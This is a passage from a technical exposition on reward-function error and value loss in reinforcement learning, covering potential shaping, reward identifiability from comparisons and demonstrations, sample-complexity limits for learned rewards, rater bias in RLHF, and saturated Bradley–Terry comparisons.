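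Some researchers still work on minimising the residual because iterative methods can diverge when they use approximate functions. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, analyse it for finding good policies rather than evaluating given ones. They prove that their gradient method approaches points where no small change gives a first-order improvement, though these need not be the best solutions. They also show that the sum of squared residuals over N state-action pairs lies between (1−γ)²/N and (1+γ)²N times the squared distance to Q⋆. For the workshop's four pairs and γ = 0.9, these factors are 0.0025 and 14.4, so the sum constrains the distance only loosely.

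Other methods aim to correct the predictions after training. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups states that have the same predicted value and adjusts the predictions until the average residual in each group is zero. This removes systematic errors, but it cannot separate states to which the original predictor wrongly gave the same value. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) adds a second model that estimates the errors of the first. If the second model is trained to predict residuals, even perfect predictions may not determine the value errors, because a state's value error also depends on the residuals in later states. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and two states both have a residual of zero. If the residual at every later step is 1 after the first state and zero after the second, their value errors are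 9 and 0.

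## Reward differences that cost nothing

Adding the same amount to every estimated value leaves the greedy policy unchanged. Some changes to the reward function, including large ones, also leave the optimal policy unchanged. A small uniform error is therefore sufficient for a small loss but not necessary.

### Constants, positive factors and potentials

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every policy. Multiplying every reward by a positive number k multiplies the value of every policy by k. Neither change affects which policy is best.

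Potential shaping has the same property. Choose any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because all the other terms cancel. Every policy's value from a state s therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), and so every policy keeps its value loss. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this transformation in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the result to objectives with an entropy bonus.

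With discounting, adding a constant c to the reward is a case of shaping. If Φ is −c/(1−γ) in every state, then γΦ − Φ = c. This fails at γ = 1, because a constant potential then adds nothing. It also fails if the constant stops when a task ends, since a bonus for every step before the end favours longer runs.

In the workshop, all three changes produce a large uniform error and no loss:

| Approximate reward R̂ | Uniform error ε | Bound 2ε/(1−γ) | Loss |
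|---|---|---|---|
| R + 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3R | 36 | 720 | 0 |
| R shaped with Φ = V⋆ | 20 | 400 | 0 |

In the last row, the rewards 11, 18, 0 and 5 become 0, −2, 0 and −4. These new rewards show how far each action falls short of the best one in its state, so an owner with this reward could consider only the immediate reward and still act optimally. In lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) suggests approximating V⋆ to find a useful potential.

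Other bonuses can change the best policy. In Klassen's example, a cyclist loses 1 per step and gets a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back then earn 1 in total, so riding back and forth for ever beats arriving. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, each step back carries a penalty of 3, and the round trip earns −2. Ng, Harada and Russell prove that potential-based shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes that preserve the best policy whatever the transitions are.

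Skalse and colleagues use an exact criterion in *STARC* for a single known set of transitions. When rewards depend only on the state and action, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by shaping and multiplication by a positive constant.

### Sharper bounds

The midpoint correction for value errors also works for rewards. Adding the midpoint of R − R̂ to R̂ leaves its optimal policies unchanged and brings it within half the span of R − R̂ from R everywhere, so the basic theorem gives

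loss ≤ span(R − R̂)/(1−γ).

The span never exceeds 2ε, so this bound is never worse than the original. With the owner's estimates, R − R̂ ranges from −4 to 0, and the bound falls from 80 to 40.

The same argument works for any factor k and potential Φ. Let

R̂′(s, a) = kR̂(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Any policy that is optimal for R̂ is also optimal for R̂′, so

loss ≤ (2/(1−γ)) × min ‖R − R̂′‖, with the minimum over k ≥ 0 and all Φ.

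The case k = 0 causes no difficulty, because every policy is then optimal for R̂′. Finding the minimum is a linear programme.

In the workshop, the best choice is k ≈ 1.07, Φ(sound) ≈ 19.0 and Φ(worn) ≈ 13.4. These values change the owner's estimates from 11, 22, 0 and 7 to 9.86, 19.14, 1.14 and 6.14, each 1.14 away from the true reward. The bound is now 22.8, about twice the actual loss of 11. The owner could not do this calculation in advance because it uses R.

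Even this bound can be far above the loss. Suppose one state has three actions, with true rewards R of 2, 1 and 0, and R̂ gives them 2, 0 and 1. The first action is best under both, so the loss is zero. But no allowed change makes R̂ equal to R. With only one state, a potential gives every action the same bonus, as *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) notes, and multiplying by a positive factor cannot reverse the order of the other two actions. The closest match halves R̂ and adds 0.25, which leaves an error of 0.75 for every action. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 15, and the largest possible loss is 20.

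R̂ ranks the two inferior actions in the wrong order, which is harmless only while the best action is available. A planner that had to choose between those two would follow R̂ to the action that earns 0 and lose 10. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) similarly suggest preserving the whole ranking of policies, because practical algorithms may not find the best one.

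They also describe every reward that has the same optimal actions as R. Any function Ψ of the state can serve as the new optimal value. Each action that is optimal under R then gets exactly the reward that satisfies the Bellman equation for Ψ, and every other action gets any reward below the amount that would satisfy it. This allows far more rewards than shaping and rescaling do.

### What comparisons reveal

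When R̂ comes from data, these invariances limit what the data can determine. A language-model reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Developers often train it on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring y to y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))).

The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that adding any amount b(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x leaves every comparison probability unchanged. Two reward models can therefore be arbitrarily far apart in uniform distance and still fit any amount of comparison data equally well.

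The missing constant does not affect which answer to a given prompt is best, but it can affect which action is best when actions also influence the next state. Suppose an assessor compares the workshop's actions only within the same state and only by the day's earnings. Adding 3 to both rewards for a worn machine changes none of these comparisons. But it makes a worn machine look less bad, so the owner runs the sound machine hard and loses 11.

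According to *ResponseRank* (2025), comparisons give meaningful relative scores only for items linked by similar comparisons in the training data. If people compare poems only with other poems, the data cannot show whether a good poem should score higher than a good piece of code.

The Bradley–Terry model determines the scale of the scores, but only because it assumes a fixed amount of noise in people's choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise vary between responses. Doubling all scores and all noise levels then leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the choices don't determine the scale either. The paper recovers both the scores and the noise levels by adding two kinds of label for single responses, which it calls anchors.

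Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that people's noisy comparisons of complete runs determine the reward up to shaping with a potential that is equal in all starting states. If people also compare fragments of any length, including single steps and empty fragments, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition.

Perfectly accurate comparisons reveal only the order of the returns, whereas the frequency of mistakes in noisy ones also shows how far apart two returns are. In environments with random transitions, the order alone may not be enough to find an optimal policy. The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on unlimited data and on people making mistakes exactly as the model assumes.

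### What demonstrations reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning often assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. In the maximum-entropy version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q includes an entropy bonus for future randomness. With the workshop's true rewards, an owner who chooses this way runs a sound machine hard on 11 per cent of mornings and runs a worn one as it is on 1.7 per cent.

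The owner's behaviour can reveal only these two percentages, but the reward function has four entries. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in general, choices identify only the differences in Q between actions in the same state, which leaves one unknown number, c(s), per state. Adding c(s) to every action-value in state s is the same as shaping the reward with Φ = −c, so the unknown numbers form a potential.

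*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that log π(a | s), the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities, is always a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. In the workshop, the entries of this reward are about −0.12, −2.20, −0.02 and −4.10. One of them differs from the matching entry of the true reward by more than 20 units, but the difference in value between any two policies is exactly the same under both rewards.

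To single out one reward, a researcher must add a normalisation, a condition that only one of the candidates satisfies. The paper fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen distribution over actions. The simplest version assumes that the reward of one action in each state, often a "do nothing" option with reward 0, is known. Only one candidate satisfies the condition because the required potential solves a Bellman equation for a fixed policy, which has exactly one solution.

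Suppose the workshop's accounts show that a gentle run earns 11 and a repair earns 0. If we start from log π, the potential that gives these two actions those rewards is about −111.2 for a sound machine and −91.0 for a worn one. The same potential gives the other two actions their true rewards, 18 and 5.

If the accounts wrongly record the earnings from a repair as 3, the same method gives 11, 15.55, 3 and 5.55. This mistake is harmless in the current workshop because the two rewards differ only by shaping. But shaping depends on the transitions. If the owner buys a new machine that becomes worn after only 36 per cent of hard runs, running it hard from the sound state is worth 113.3, and running it gently is worth 110. The wrongly normalised reward still favours gentle running, so the owner loses 3.3.

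Observing the same person in two environments can remove most of this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2021 proof that two sufficiently different sets of transitions identify the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state and action. If rewards can also depend on the next state, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that data from one environment don't limit the expected reward in another environment for any state-action pair whose transitions differ there.

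A second dataset can also supply a normalisation. In a simulation with 20 actions, the 2025 paper combined observed choices with separate records of states and outcomes, which gave the average reward in each state. With 5,000 runs of these records, the mean squared error of the recovered reward was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when the method relied on an action whose reward was known to be 0.

Other assumptions remain untested. If people choose more randomly than the model assumes, the method recovers the reward on the wrong scale, because choices determine only the ratio of reward to randomness. If their choices do not follow the model at any level of randomness, the method still returns a unique reward, but it may not be the one they actually have.

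### Comparing rewards without a "true" zero or scale

Since demonstrations leave a whole class of rewards possible, the distance from R̂ to "the" true reward has no meaning until someone chooses a normalisation. A STARC distance applies the same normalisation to both rewards before comparing them. One version replaces each reward by its advantage under a fixed policy:

R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) − V^π(s).

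This removes any difference due to shaping, and dividing by the size of the result removes any difference in scale. If π runs the workshop's machine gently and repairs it when it is worn, the true reward becomes 0, −2, 0 and −4, and the owner's estimate becomes 0, 2, 0 and −2. Dividing each by its largest absolute entry leaves a difference of 1.5 for a hard run, out of a possible 2. The raw error for a hard run, 4 in 18, did not show that R̂ had reversed the order of the two actions.

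Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance bounds the worst-case loss both above and below. Their worst case covers every pair of policies that R̂ might rank wrongly, not only the optimal ones, so the result is consistent with the three-action example.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead weight errors in the reward's parameters by how strongly they affect the fit to the demonstrations, so errors that cannot be detected from the behaviour get zero weight. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes keeping the whole set of plausible rewards and making decisions that are robust across it.

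### Rewards without an upper or lower limit

In some problems the uniform error is infinite. Suppose a controller's reward is −(s² + a²), where s is the distance from a target and a is the effort used. If R̂ overstates the s² term by 1 per cent, it differs from the true reward by 0.01s², which grows without limit if s can. The bound in the basic theorem is then infinite, even though the loss from any particular starting point may be small.

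Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, measure errors relative to a weight w(s) ≥ 1 that grows with the state. Let ε_w be the largest value of |R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)|/w(s). Suppose that under both π⋆ and π̂, the expected weight of the next state is at most κ times the current weight, with γκ < 1. After t steps the expected weight is at most κ^t w(s), so the error at that step contributes at most ε_w(γκ)^t w(s). Adding up the steps and comparing the two policies as in the basic theorem gives

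loss from s ≤ 2ε_w w(s)/(1−γκ).

Setting w = 1 and κ = 1 recovers the original bound. With γ = 0.9, κ = 1.05 and ε_w = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.36 starting from a state of weight 1 and at most 36 starting from a state of weight 100.

Their full result also allows errors in the transitions. It needs the growth condition only for a few policies, whereas the weighted bound of Ávila Pires and Szepesvári needs it for every action. This difference matters even when rewards are bounded. In their main example, a shop holds between −500 and 500 items, with negative numbers for unfilled orders, and γ = 0.75. Average demand is 4 items per period and storing an item costs 4.0, but the shop's model uses 5 items and 3.8. The weight is 1 plus a small multiple of the cost of the current stock. This multiple can be at most 0.000175 if the condition must hold for every action, which makes the weight almost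 constant, but it can be 0.015 if the condition must hold only for the relevant policies.

With the larger multiple, the weighted bound was only slightly tighter than the uniform one at most stock levels, but much tighter between −10 and 10. This range matters most because the shop's policy soon brings the stock to between −8 and 2 and keeps it there.

Bozkurt and colleagues tighten the bound further by replacing the true cost c with α₁c + α₂, where α₁ is positive, and dividing the resulting bound by α₁. If the model's cost is 2c + 1 and its transitions are correct, the bound is zero. In the shop, α₁ = 0.98 and α₂ = 0.8 gave a tighter bound than the original cost.

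A constant can even cancel an error in the transitions. When the dynamics are linear and costs are quadratic, a wrong noise variance changes the expected future cost by the same amount for every state and action, so a suitable α₂ removes the difference. If the model leaves out the noise but is otherwise correct, the bound is zero. This agrees with certainty equivalence, the classical result that the best controller for the noise-free system is also best for the noisy one.

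## Whether a learned reward can be uniformly accurate

The bound of 2ε/(1−γ) is useful only if we know an ε that holds at every state-action pair, ignoring harmless differences such as shaping. When R̂ is learned from data, guaranteeing a small ε is easy in some problems and infeasible in others, depending on how many pairs there are, how their rewards are related, and how people give feedback.

### Rating every pair in a table

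Suppose that people rate each state-action pair separately on a scale from 0 to 1, and that their ratings are independent and correct on average. R̂ is the mean rating of each pair. By Hoeffding's inequality, the mean of n ratings is off by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). With N pairs, the probability that at least one mean is off by more than ε is at most N times as large, which is called a union bound. To keep this probability below δ, we need

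n ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05, a million pairs and 95 per cent confidence, n is about 3,500 ratings per pair, for a total of 3.5 billion. At γ = 0.99, this accuracy guarantees a value loss of at most 10 out of a possible 100.

A single pair would need 738 ratings for the same ε and confidence, and requiring accuracy at every one of a million pairs raises the number per pair only by a factor of less than five. Halving ε quadruples the number of ratings. Fewer are needed if only the average error has to be small. The variance of a rating is at most ¼, so 100 ratings per pair are enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.05.

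In the workshop, errors below 0.55 are harmless from the sound state. If daily earnings vary within a range of 20 units, the formula gives about 3,400 recorded days for each of the four pairs, or 37 years in total. This number is large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest earnings that fit in the range. If their standard deviation is only 2, about 80 days per pair are enough.

A table of rewards works only if someone can rate every entry. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token answers to a single prompt. With so many possible answers, a learner has to infer the rewards of most prompt-answer pairs from the rewards of other pairs.

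### Linear rewards

In a linear model, the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the state-action pair. Only the d weights are unknown, so ratings of a few pairs determine the rewards of all the others.

The accuracy of the learned reward depends heavily on which pairs the learner measures. Suppose the reward is a straight-line function of one number between 0 and 1, and each measurement is off by at most β. If the learner measures at 0 and 1, the fitted line is off by at most β everywhere between them. If it measures at 0.4 and 0.5, the two errors can tilt the line enough to make it off by 11β at 1.

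Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, for any finite set of feature vectors, n ratings can be distributed so that the variance of the fitted reward at every pair is at most d/n times the variance of a single rating. The calculation used for the table then gives about 3,500 ratings per feature instead of per pair. With 100 features, that is 350,000 ratings instead of the table's 3.5 billion.

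Real rewards are rarely exactly linear. Let ζ be the largest difference between the true reward and the best linear approximation to it. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove that a learner can query at most 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen pairs and, if the answers are exact, obtain a uniform error of at most

ζ(1 + √(2d)).

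The fitted reward at any state-action pair is a weighted sum of the answers at the queried pairs. The misfit at those pairs is multiplied by the same weights, whose absolute values can sum to as much as √(2d) for d features. With 100 features, fitting the reward takes about 630 queries, and a misfit of 0.01 can grow to an error of 0.15.

Avoiding the growth with √d can take far more queries. For some sets of features, finding an action whose reward is within Δ of the best takes at least ½ exp((d−1)ζ²/(8Δ²)) queries. With 1,000 features, getting within 2ζ can take at least 18 trillion queries, while about 7,750 are enough to get within 92ζ.

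The hard case is finding one good action among many. A high-dimensional space can hold an enormous number of feature vectors that are nearly at right angles to one another. Suppose each action has one of these vectors, and one action has a reward of 1 while all the others have a reward of 0. A linear function whose weights equal the good action's features gives 1 for that action and nearly 0 for the rest, so its error is small. But a learner that doesn't know which action is good still has to try about half of them on average to find it.

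Lattimore and colleagues point out that this difficulty disappears when only the average error matters. If the test pairs come from the same distribution as the n training pairs, the expected squared error is of order d/n + ζ², where the misfit term ζ² is not multiplied by the dimension d.

### Smooth rewards

A learner can also fill in missing rewards if nearby state-action pairs have similar rewards. For example, each pair might be described by d numbers between 0 and 1, with the reward changing by at most 0.05 when no number changes by more than 0.05. The learner can then divide the space into cells of side 0.1, measure the reward at the centre of each, and use that value throughout the cell. The uniform error is at most 0.05. This takes 10^d measurements, which is 100 for two dimensions and 10 billion for ten.

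Stronger smoothness reduces this number. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) cites the classical result that, for functions with smoothness α (roughly the number of bounded derivatives), the best possible uniform error from n exact samples shrinks like n^(−α/d). Halving the error therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by 2^(d/α). In ten dimensions, this factor is 1,024 for α = 1 and 4 for α = 5.

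*Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) describes neural networks that provably learn sufficiently smooth functions at close to the best possible rate. The networks approximate polynomials with few terms, and training adjusts only their last layer, so the method differs greatly from ordinary deep learning. Many rewards are also not smooth. A collision penalty, for example, appears suddenly at the moment of contact.

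### Neural networks

Most learned rewards today come from neural networks trained without such a guarantee of smoothness. *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) studies the most favourable version of this problem, in which the true function is itself a neural network, the learner knows its architecture, and every sample is exact. The network's units are ReLUs, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace negative results with zero.

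They prove that the number of samples needed for uniform accuracy can grow exponentially with both the input dimension d and the number of layers L. If the layers have up to 3d units and every coefficient is at most c in size, a uniform error of 1/1024 requires at least

2^d × c^(dL) × (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. For 15 inputs, 7 layers and coefficients of up to 2, this is about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The high precision is not the main reason, since the theorem still requires about 10¹¹⁹ samples for an error of ½.

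The proof uses networks that are zero everywhere except for a narrow bump. If the input space is divided into more cells than there are samples, at least one cell contains no sample. A network with its bump in that cell gives the same data as a network that is zero everywhere. The learner cannot distinguish the two, so its error on one of them must be at least half the height of the bump. Networks with many layers and large coefficients can have very narrow bumps, which is why the number of samples needed is so large.

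Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because as long as the answers are all zero, they only rule out locations for the bump. Random queries also fail, because with twice as many cells as samples, at least half the cells contain no sample. The result holds for any training method and any amount of computing time.

Such a bump barely changes the average error. If it has height 1 and occupies one of 2n equal cells, it adds at most 1/(2n) to the mean squared error. Standard results in statistical learning theory therefore show that the number of samples needed for mean-square accuracy grows only polynomially with the input dimension, although finding the best-fitting network may take too long in practice.

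Berner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-dimensional function that combines a slow wave with a fast one. A network trained on 1,000 random samples had an average absolute error of 0.0028 but a largest error of 0.19, 68 times as large. If this network were a reward function and γ were 0.99, the theorem would allow a value loss of 38, although the average error might suggest a loss near 0.56.

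They also ran 8,640 training experiments in which the target was a network with random coefficients, using one or three inputs and between 100 and 100,000 samples. The largest errors were clearly above the average errors throughout, and with one input the largest errors seemed to stop shrinking as the number of samples grew. In one example, the largest error came from spikes in the target that fell between samples, much like the bumps in the proof.

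The theorem covers only ReLU networks, and it describes the worst case over all networks of a given architecture. A particular reward function may be much easier to learn, and it remained an open question how common the hard cases are. Prior knowledge about the target could also remove the difficulty, as it does for polynomials. But it is not enough to know only that networks can approximate the reward well. Grohs and Voigtlaender had already shown that, in that case, halving the uniform error multiplies the number of samples by at least about 2^d, however few parameters a good approximation needs. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) calls this mismatch between the number of parameters and the number of samples the "theory-to-practice gap".

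### Later results for smoother networks

The bump argument does not apply directly to tanh networks, so it does not show whether the problem depends on the sharp corners of ReLU functions. Tanh is smooth, and a tanh network cannot be exactly zero over a region unless it is zero everywhere.

*Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (Grohs and Trödler, June 2026) showed that rounding reintroduces the problem. A tanh network can have a bump whose tails are so small that a computer rounds them to zero. In the paper's example, the networks have 15 inputs, 12 layers of up to 45 units and coefficients of up to 2, and the computer treats values below 10⁻⁶⁹ as zero. Even with 10⁷¹ samples, the worst-case uniform error is at least 0.49.

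Five months later, the same two mathematicians proved a much more encouraging result for exact samples. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, consider networks with P parameters in which no unit is disconnected and no two units in a layer duplicate each other up to sign. They show that almost any choice of 2P + 1 sample points controls the error everywhere. If the samples are off by at most β and the fitted network misses them by at most η, its uniform error is at most

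(β + η)/κ,

where κ is a positive constant that depends on the sample points and the set of networks under consideration.

For the architecture in the June example, P is about 21,500, so about 43,000 exact samples are enough, compared with more than 10⁷¹ with rounding. The two results are compatible because κ can be extremely small. The June paper describes pairs of networks that differ by at most 2 × 10⁻⁶⁹ at every sample but by about 0.5 somewhere else. For a set containing close neighbours of such a pair, κ cannot be much above 4 × 10⁻⁶⁹, so even a tiny error in the data makes the bound useless.

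The later work avoids the need for exponentially many samples only when the data are exact or the network has a reasonably large κ. It also doesn't provide a practical way to find the right network, because its proof that gradient descent converges requires a starting point close to the solution, which a learner normally doesn't have. For human ratings, which are always noisy, the pessimistic conclusion still holds unless further assumptions exclude narrow bumps.

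### Pairs missing from the data

The calculation for a table assumed that the learner could request ratings for any pair. In many applications, the pairs come from a log of past behaviour. If each entry has a one-in-a-million chance of being a particular pair, there is a 37 per cent chance that a log of a million entries doesn't contain it. Collecting about 3,500 ratings of that pair would take a log of about 3.5 billion entries.

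However large the dataset, it contains no direct evidence about the reward of a state-action pair that the logged behaviour never produces. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and nothing links this pair to others, guessing ½ minimises the worst-case error, which is still ½. At γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is then 100, the whole range of values, even if every other reward is exact.

Suppose the workshop's owner has always repaired worn machines, and guesses that running one unrepaired would earn 10 a day when it would actually earn 5. Everything else in R̂ is correct. The optimal policy for R̂ runs a sound machine hard and never repairs a worn one. This loses 36 if the machine starts sound and 40 if it starts worn.

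When the data are comparisons, the accuracy of the learned reward also depends on how the comparisons connect the items. Suppose 101 answers are ranked by comparing each only with the next in line. If the errors in these comparisons are independent, the standard error of the difference between the first and last answers is ten times that for neighbours. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that the number of comparisons needed to rank answers correctly depends on this connectivity and on the size of the differences between their rewards, called the margin.

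Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, studies a reward model fitted to comparisons between answers from an existing language model, the reference model. Kang assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class, and that under every reward in this class the best answer beats all others by at least a fixed margin. The expected loss from choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. As with the action gap, the fitted reward only has to be accurate enough to rank the best answer first.

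Kang's "best answer" is the best among those the reference model can give, and the assumptions concern only these answers. A language model usually gives almost every string a nonzero probability, so this restriction formally excludes very little. But an answer with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ will not appear in any dataset, and the learner can judge it correctly only because the assumed class of rewards links it to answers that do appear.

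### Mistakes that raters share

Collecting more ratings averages out random mistakes, but not mistakes that all raters make in the same direction. Suppose two answers are equally good but a shared habit leads people to prefer one of them 53 per cent of the time, a shift that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses as an illustration. With 100 votes, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 3-point shift can't reliably be distinguished from chance. With 10,000 votes, the standard error is half a point, so the shift is statistically clear, and the reward model learns a reward difference of 0.12 between two equally good answers.

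The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several such habits. Raters may favour longer answers, certain formatting, or answers that agree with their stated beliefs, and the opening words of an answer can influence them disproportionately. Instructions to raters often do not mention these issues.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) models such a bias by assuming that rater k adds a personal bias θ_k to the true reward of any answer with a certain attribute, such as being long, and then chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The paper proves that if enough raters judge the same comparisons, their votes determine the difference between any two raters' biases but not the average bias. This is because adding any amount c to the reward of all answers with the attribute, and subtracting c from every rater's bias, leaves the probability of every vote unchanged.

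The data therefore fit two explanations equally well: the attribute is valuable, or everyone overrates it. Unlike a constant added to the rewards of all answers to a prompt, this ambiguity affects which answer is best. Using only comparisons between two answers that both have the attribute, or both lack it, removes the bias, but then the data don't show how answers with the attribute compare with answers without it.

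If the shared bias is 1, the fitted reward R̂ approaches the true reward R plus 1 for every answer with the attribute. R − R̂ then has a span of 1, however many people vote. For a single answer (γ = 0), the loss can be almost 1, because R̂ ranks an answer with the attribute above one without it whose true reward is higher by slightly less than 1.

Ferrara and colleagues tested the effect on a language model by signing the answers in an existing dataset with first names that suggested a gender and an ethnicity. They simulated 60 raters with an average bias of about 1, enough for the favoured signature to win 73 per cent of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. They then trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Before training, the model used the signatures equally often, but afterwards it gave the favoured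 one a probability of 0.96.

Their own method estimates the biases during training and removed 81 to 95 per cent of this shift. With real raters who favoured longer answers, it removed about half of the increase in length. But the method cannot determine from the votes how much of the preference to remove. Someone has to decide whether to keep the attribute as common as it was before training or to aim for a chosen frequency. The right choice is obvious for the planted signatures, since a name has no bearing on quality, but not for length, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

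Inattention causes a related problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate reward from a rater's attention and default choices. When attention varies from one question to another, a fitted Bradley–Terry model can reverse the true order. Lower attention also makes each label less informative, and when attention is already low, halving it cuts the information per label to about a quarter.

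Reward models can also be more biased than people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers, one of which had been altered to exaggerate a superficial feature, for example by padding it with redundant phrases. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. Better training data can help with this, and the paper proposes adding examples that penalise the superficial feature.

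### Saturated comparisons

Even unbiased comparisons reveal little about the size of large differences in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose reward is higher by D wins with probability σ(D) = 1/(1 + exp(−D)). When D is large, this probability is close to 1 and barely changes as D grows, and the comparison is called saturated.

Suppose people compare the same two answers n times, and the learner estimates D from the share of wins. For large n, the standard error of the estimate is

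1/√(n σ′(D)), where σ′(D) = σ(D)(1 − σ(D)) is the slope of the curve.

A standard error of 1 therefore takes 1/σ′(D) comparisons, which equals exp(D) + 2 + exp(−D).

| True difference D | Probability that the better answer wins | Comparisons for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 57 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 405 |
| 8 | 0.99966 | 2,983 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,028 |

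At a difference of 8, the worse answer wins about once in 3,000 comparisons. A learner can judge the size of the difference only from these rare upsets, so one that has never seen an upset can't tell 8 from 10 or 20. The formula is only approximate for small numbers of comparisons, but the exponential growth is real. The error bounds for whole sets of items in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) also contain a factor that is exponential in the differences between scores.

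Intermediate answers can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. If three answers lie between the two, each 2 units from the next, the learner can estimate four differences of 2 and add them up. Estimating the total with a standard error of 1 then takes about 150 comparisons instead of 3,000.

A similar idea helps when the aim is a good policy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that earlier guarantees for learning from fresh comparisons all grew exponentially with R_max, the range of the rewards. Many algorithms compared the current model's answers with those of the original, untrained model. Once the current model wins nearly every time, these comparisons no longer show how to improve it.

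The algorithm works in rounds and uses the policy from each round as the opponent in the next. As long as the opponent is much worse than the best policy, a round improves on it by at least a constant amount, so about R_max rounds are enough. The total number of comparisons is proportional to R_max⁷/Δ², where Δ is the permitted loss. This was the first such bound to grow only polynomially with the range, but R_max⁷ is smaller than exp(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21.

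An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter language model compared the two kinds of opponent while keeping the rest of the training method fixed. The distribution of rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds when one answer in each pair came from the original model, but it changed noticeably when both came from the current model.

*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this line of work to reward functions of almost any form. In each of T rounds, the algorithm picks the answer that looks best under the current estimate. It then picks a second answer that might also be good and for which the plausible reward functions disagree about the difference in reward between the two. The main term in the bound on total loss grows with T but only polynomially with the range of rewards. A second term still contains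 an exponential factor but grows only with the logarithm of T, so it can dominate at first and becomes negligible in the long run.

Both algorithms find good answers without making R̂ uniformly accurate. They don't need to measure large reward differences precisely, because an answer that loses nearly every comparison is a poor choice whether it is worse by 8 or by 20.

Once actions have uncertain outcomes, however, the size of a large difference can matter. In the driving example, a completed trip is worth 1, staying parked 0 and a crash −1,000,000. People would always prefer the completed trip to the crash, whether the crash were worth −1,000,000 or −100, so no realistic number of these comparisons could distinguish the two values. But a car that used −100 would accept a crash on one trip in 101. Comparing staying parked with a trip that has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash would be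 more informative. These options have nearly equal expected rewards, so people's answers would not be saturated, provided they can judge such small probabilities.

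## Rewards that are accurate only on average

Even when data cannot make R̂ accurate at every state-action pair, they can still make it accurate on average. The value lost by optimising R̂ then depends on the size of its errors at the pairs visited by the best policy π⋆ and by the policy π̂ that the planner chooses.

### Underrating the best policy and overrating the chosen one

Grouping the terms of the earlier occupancy bound by policy gives

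V⋆ − V^π̂ ≤ (1/(1−γ)) × [ Σ d^π⋆(s, a) (R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)) + Σ d^π̂(s, a) (R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)) ].

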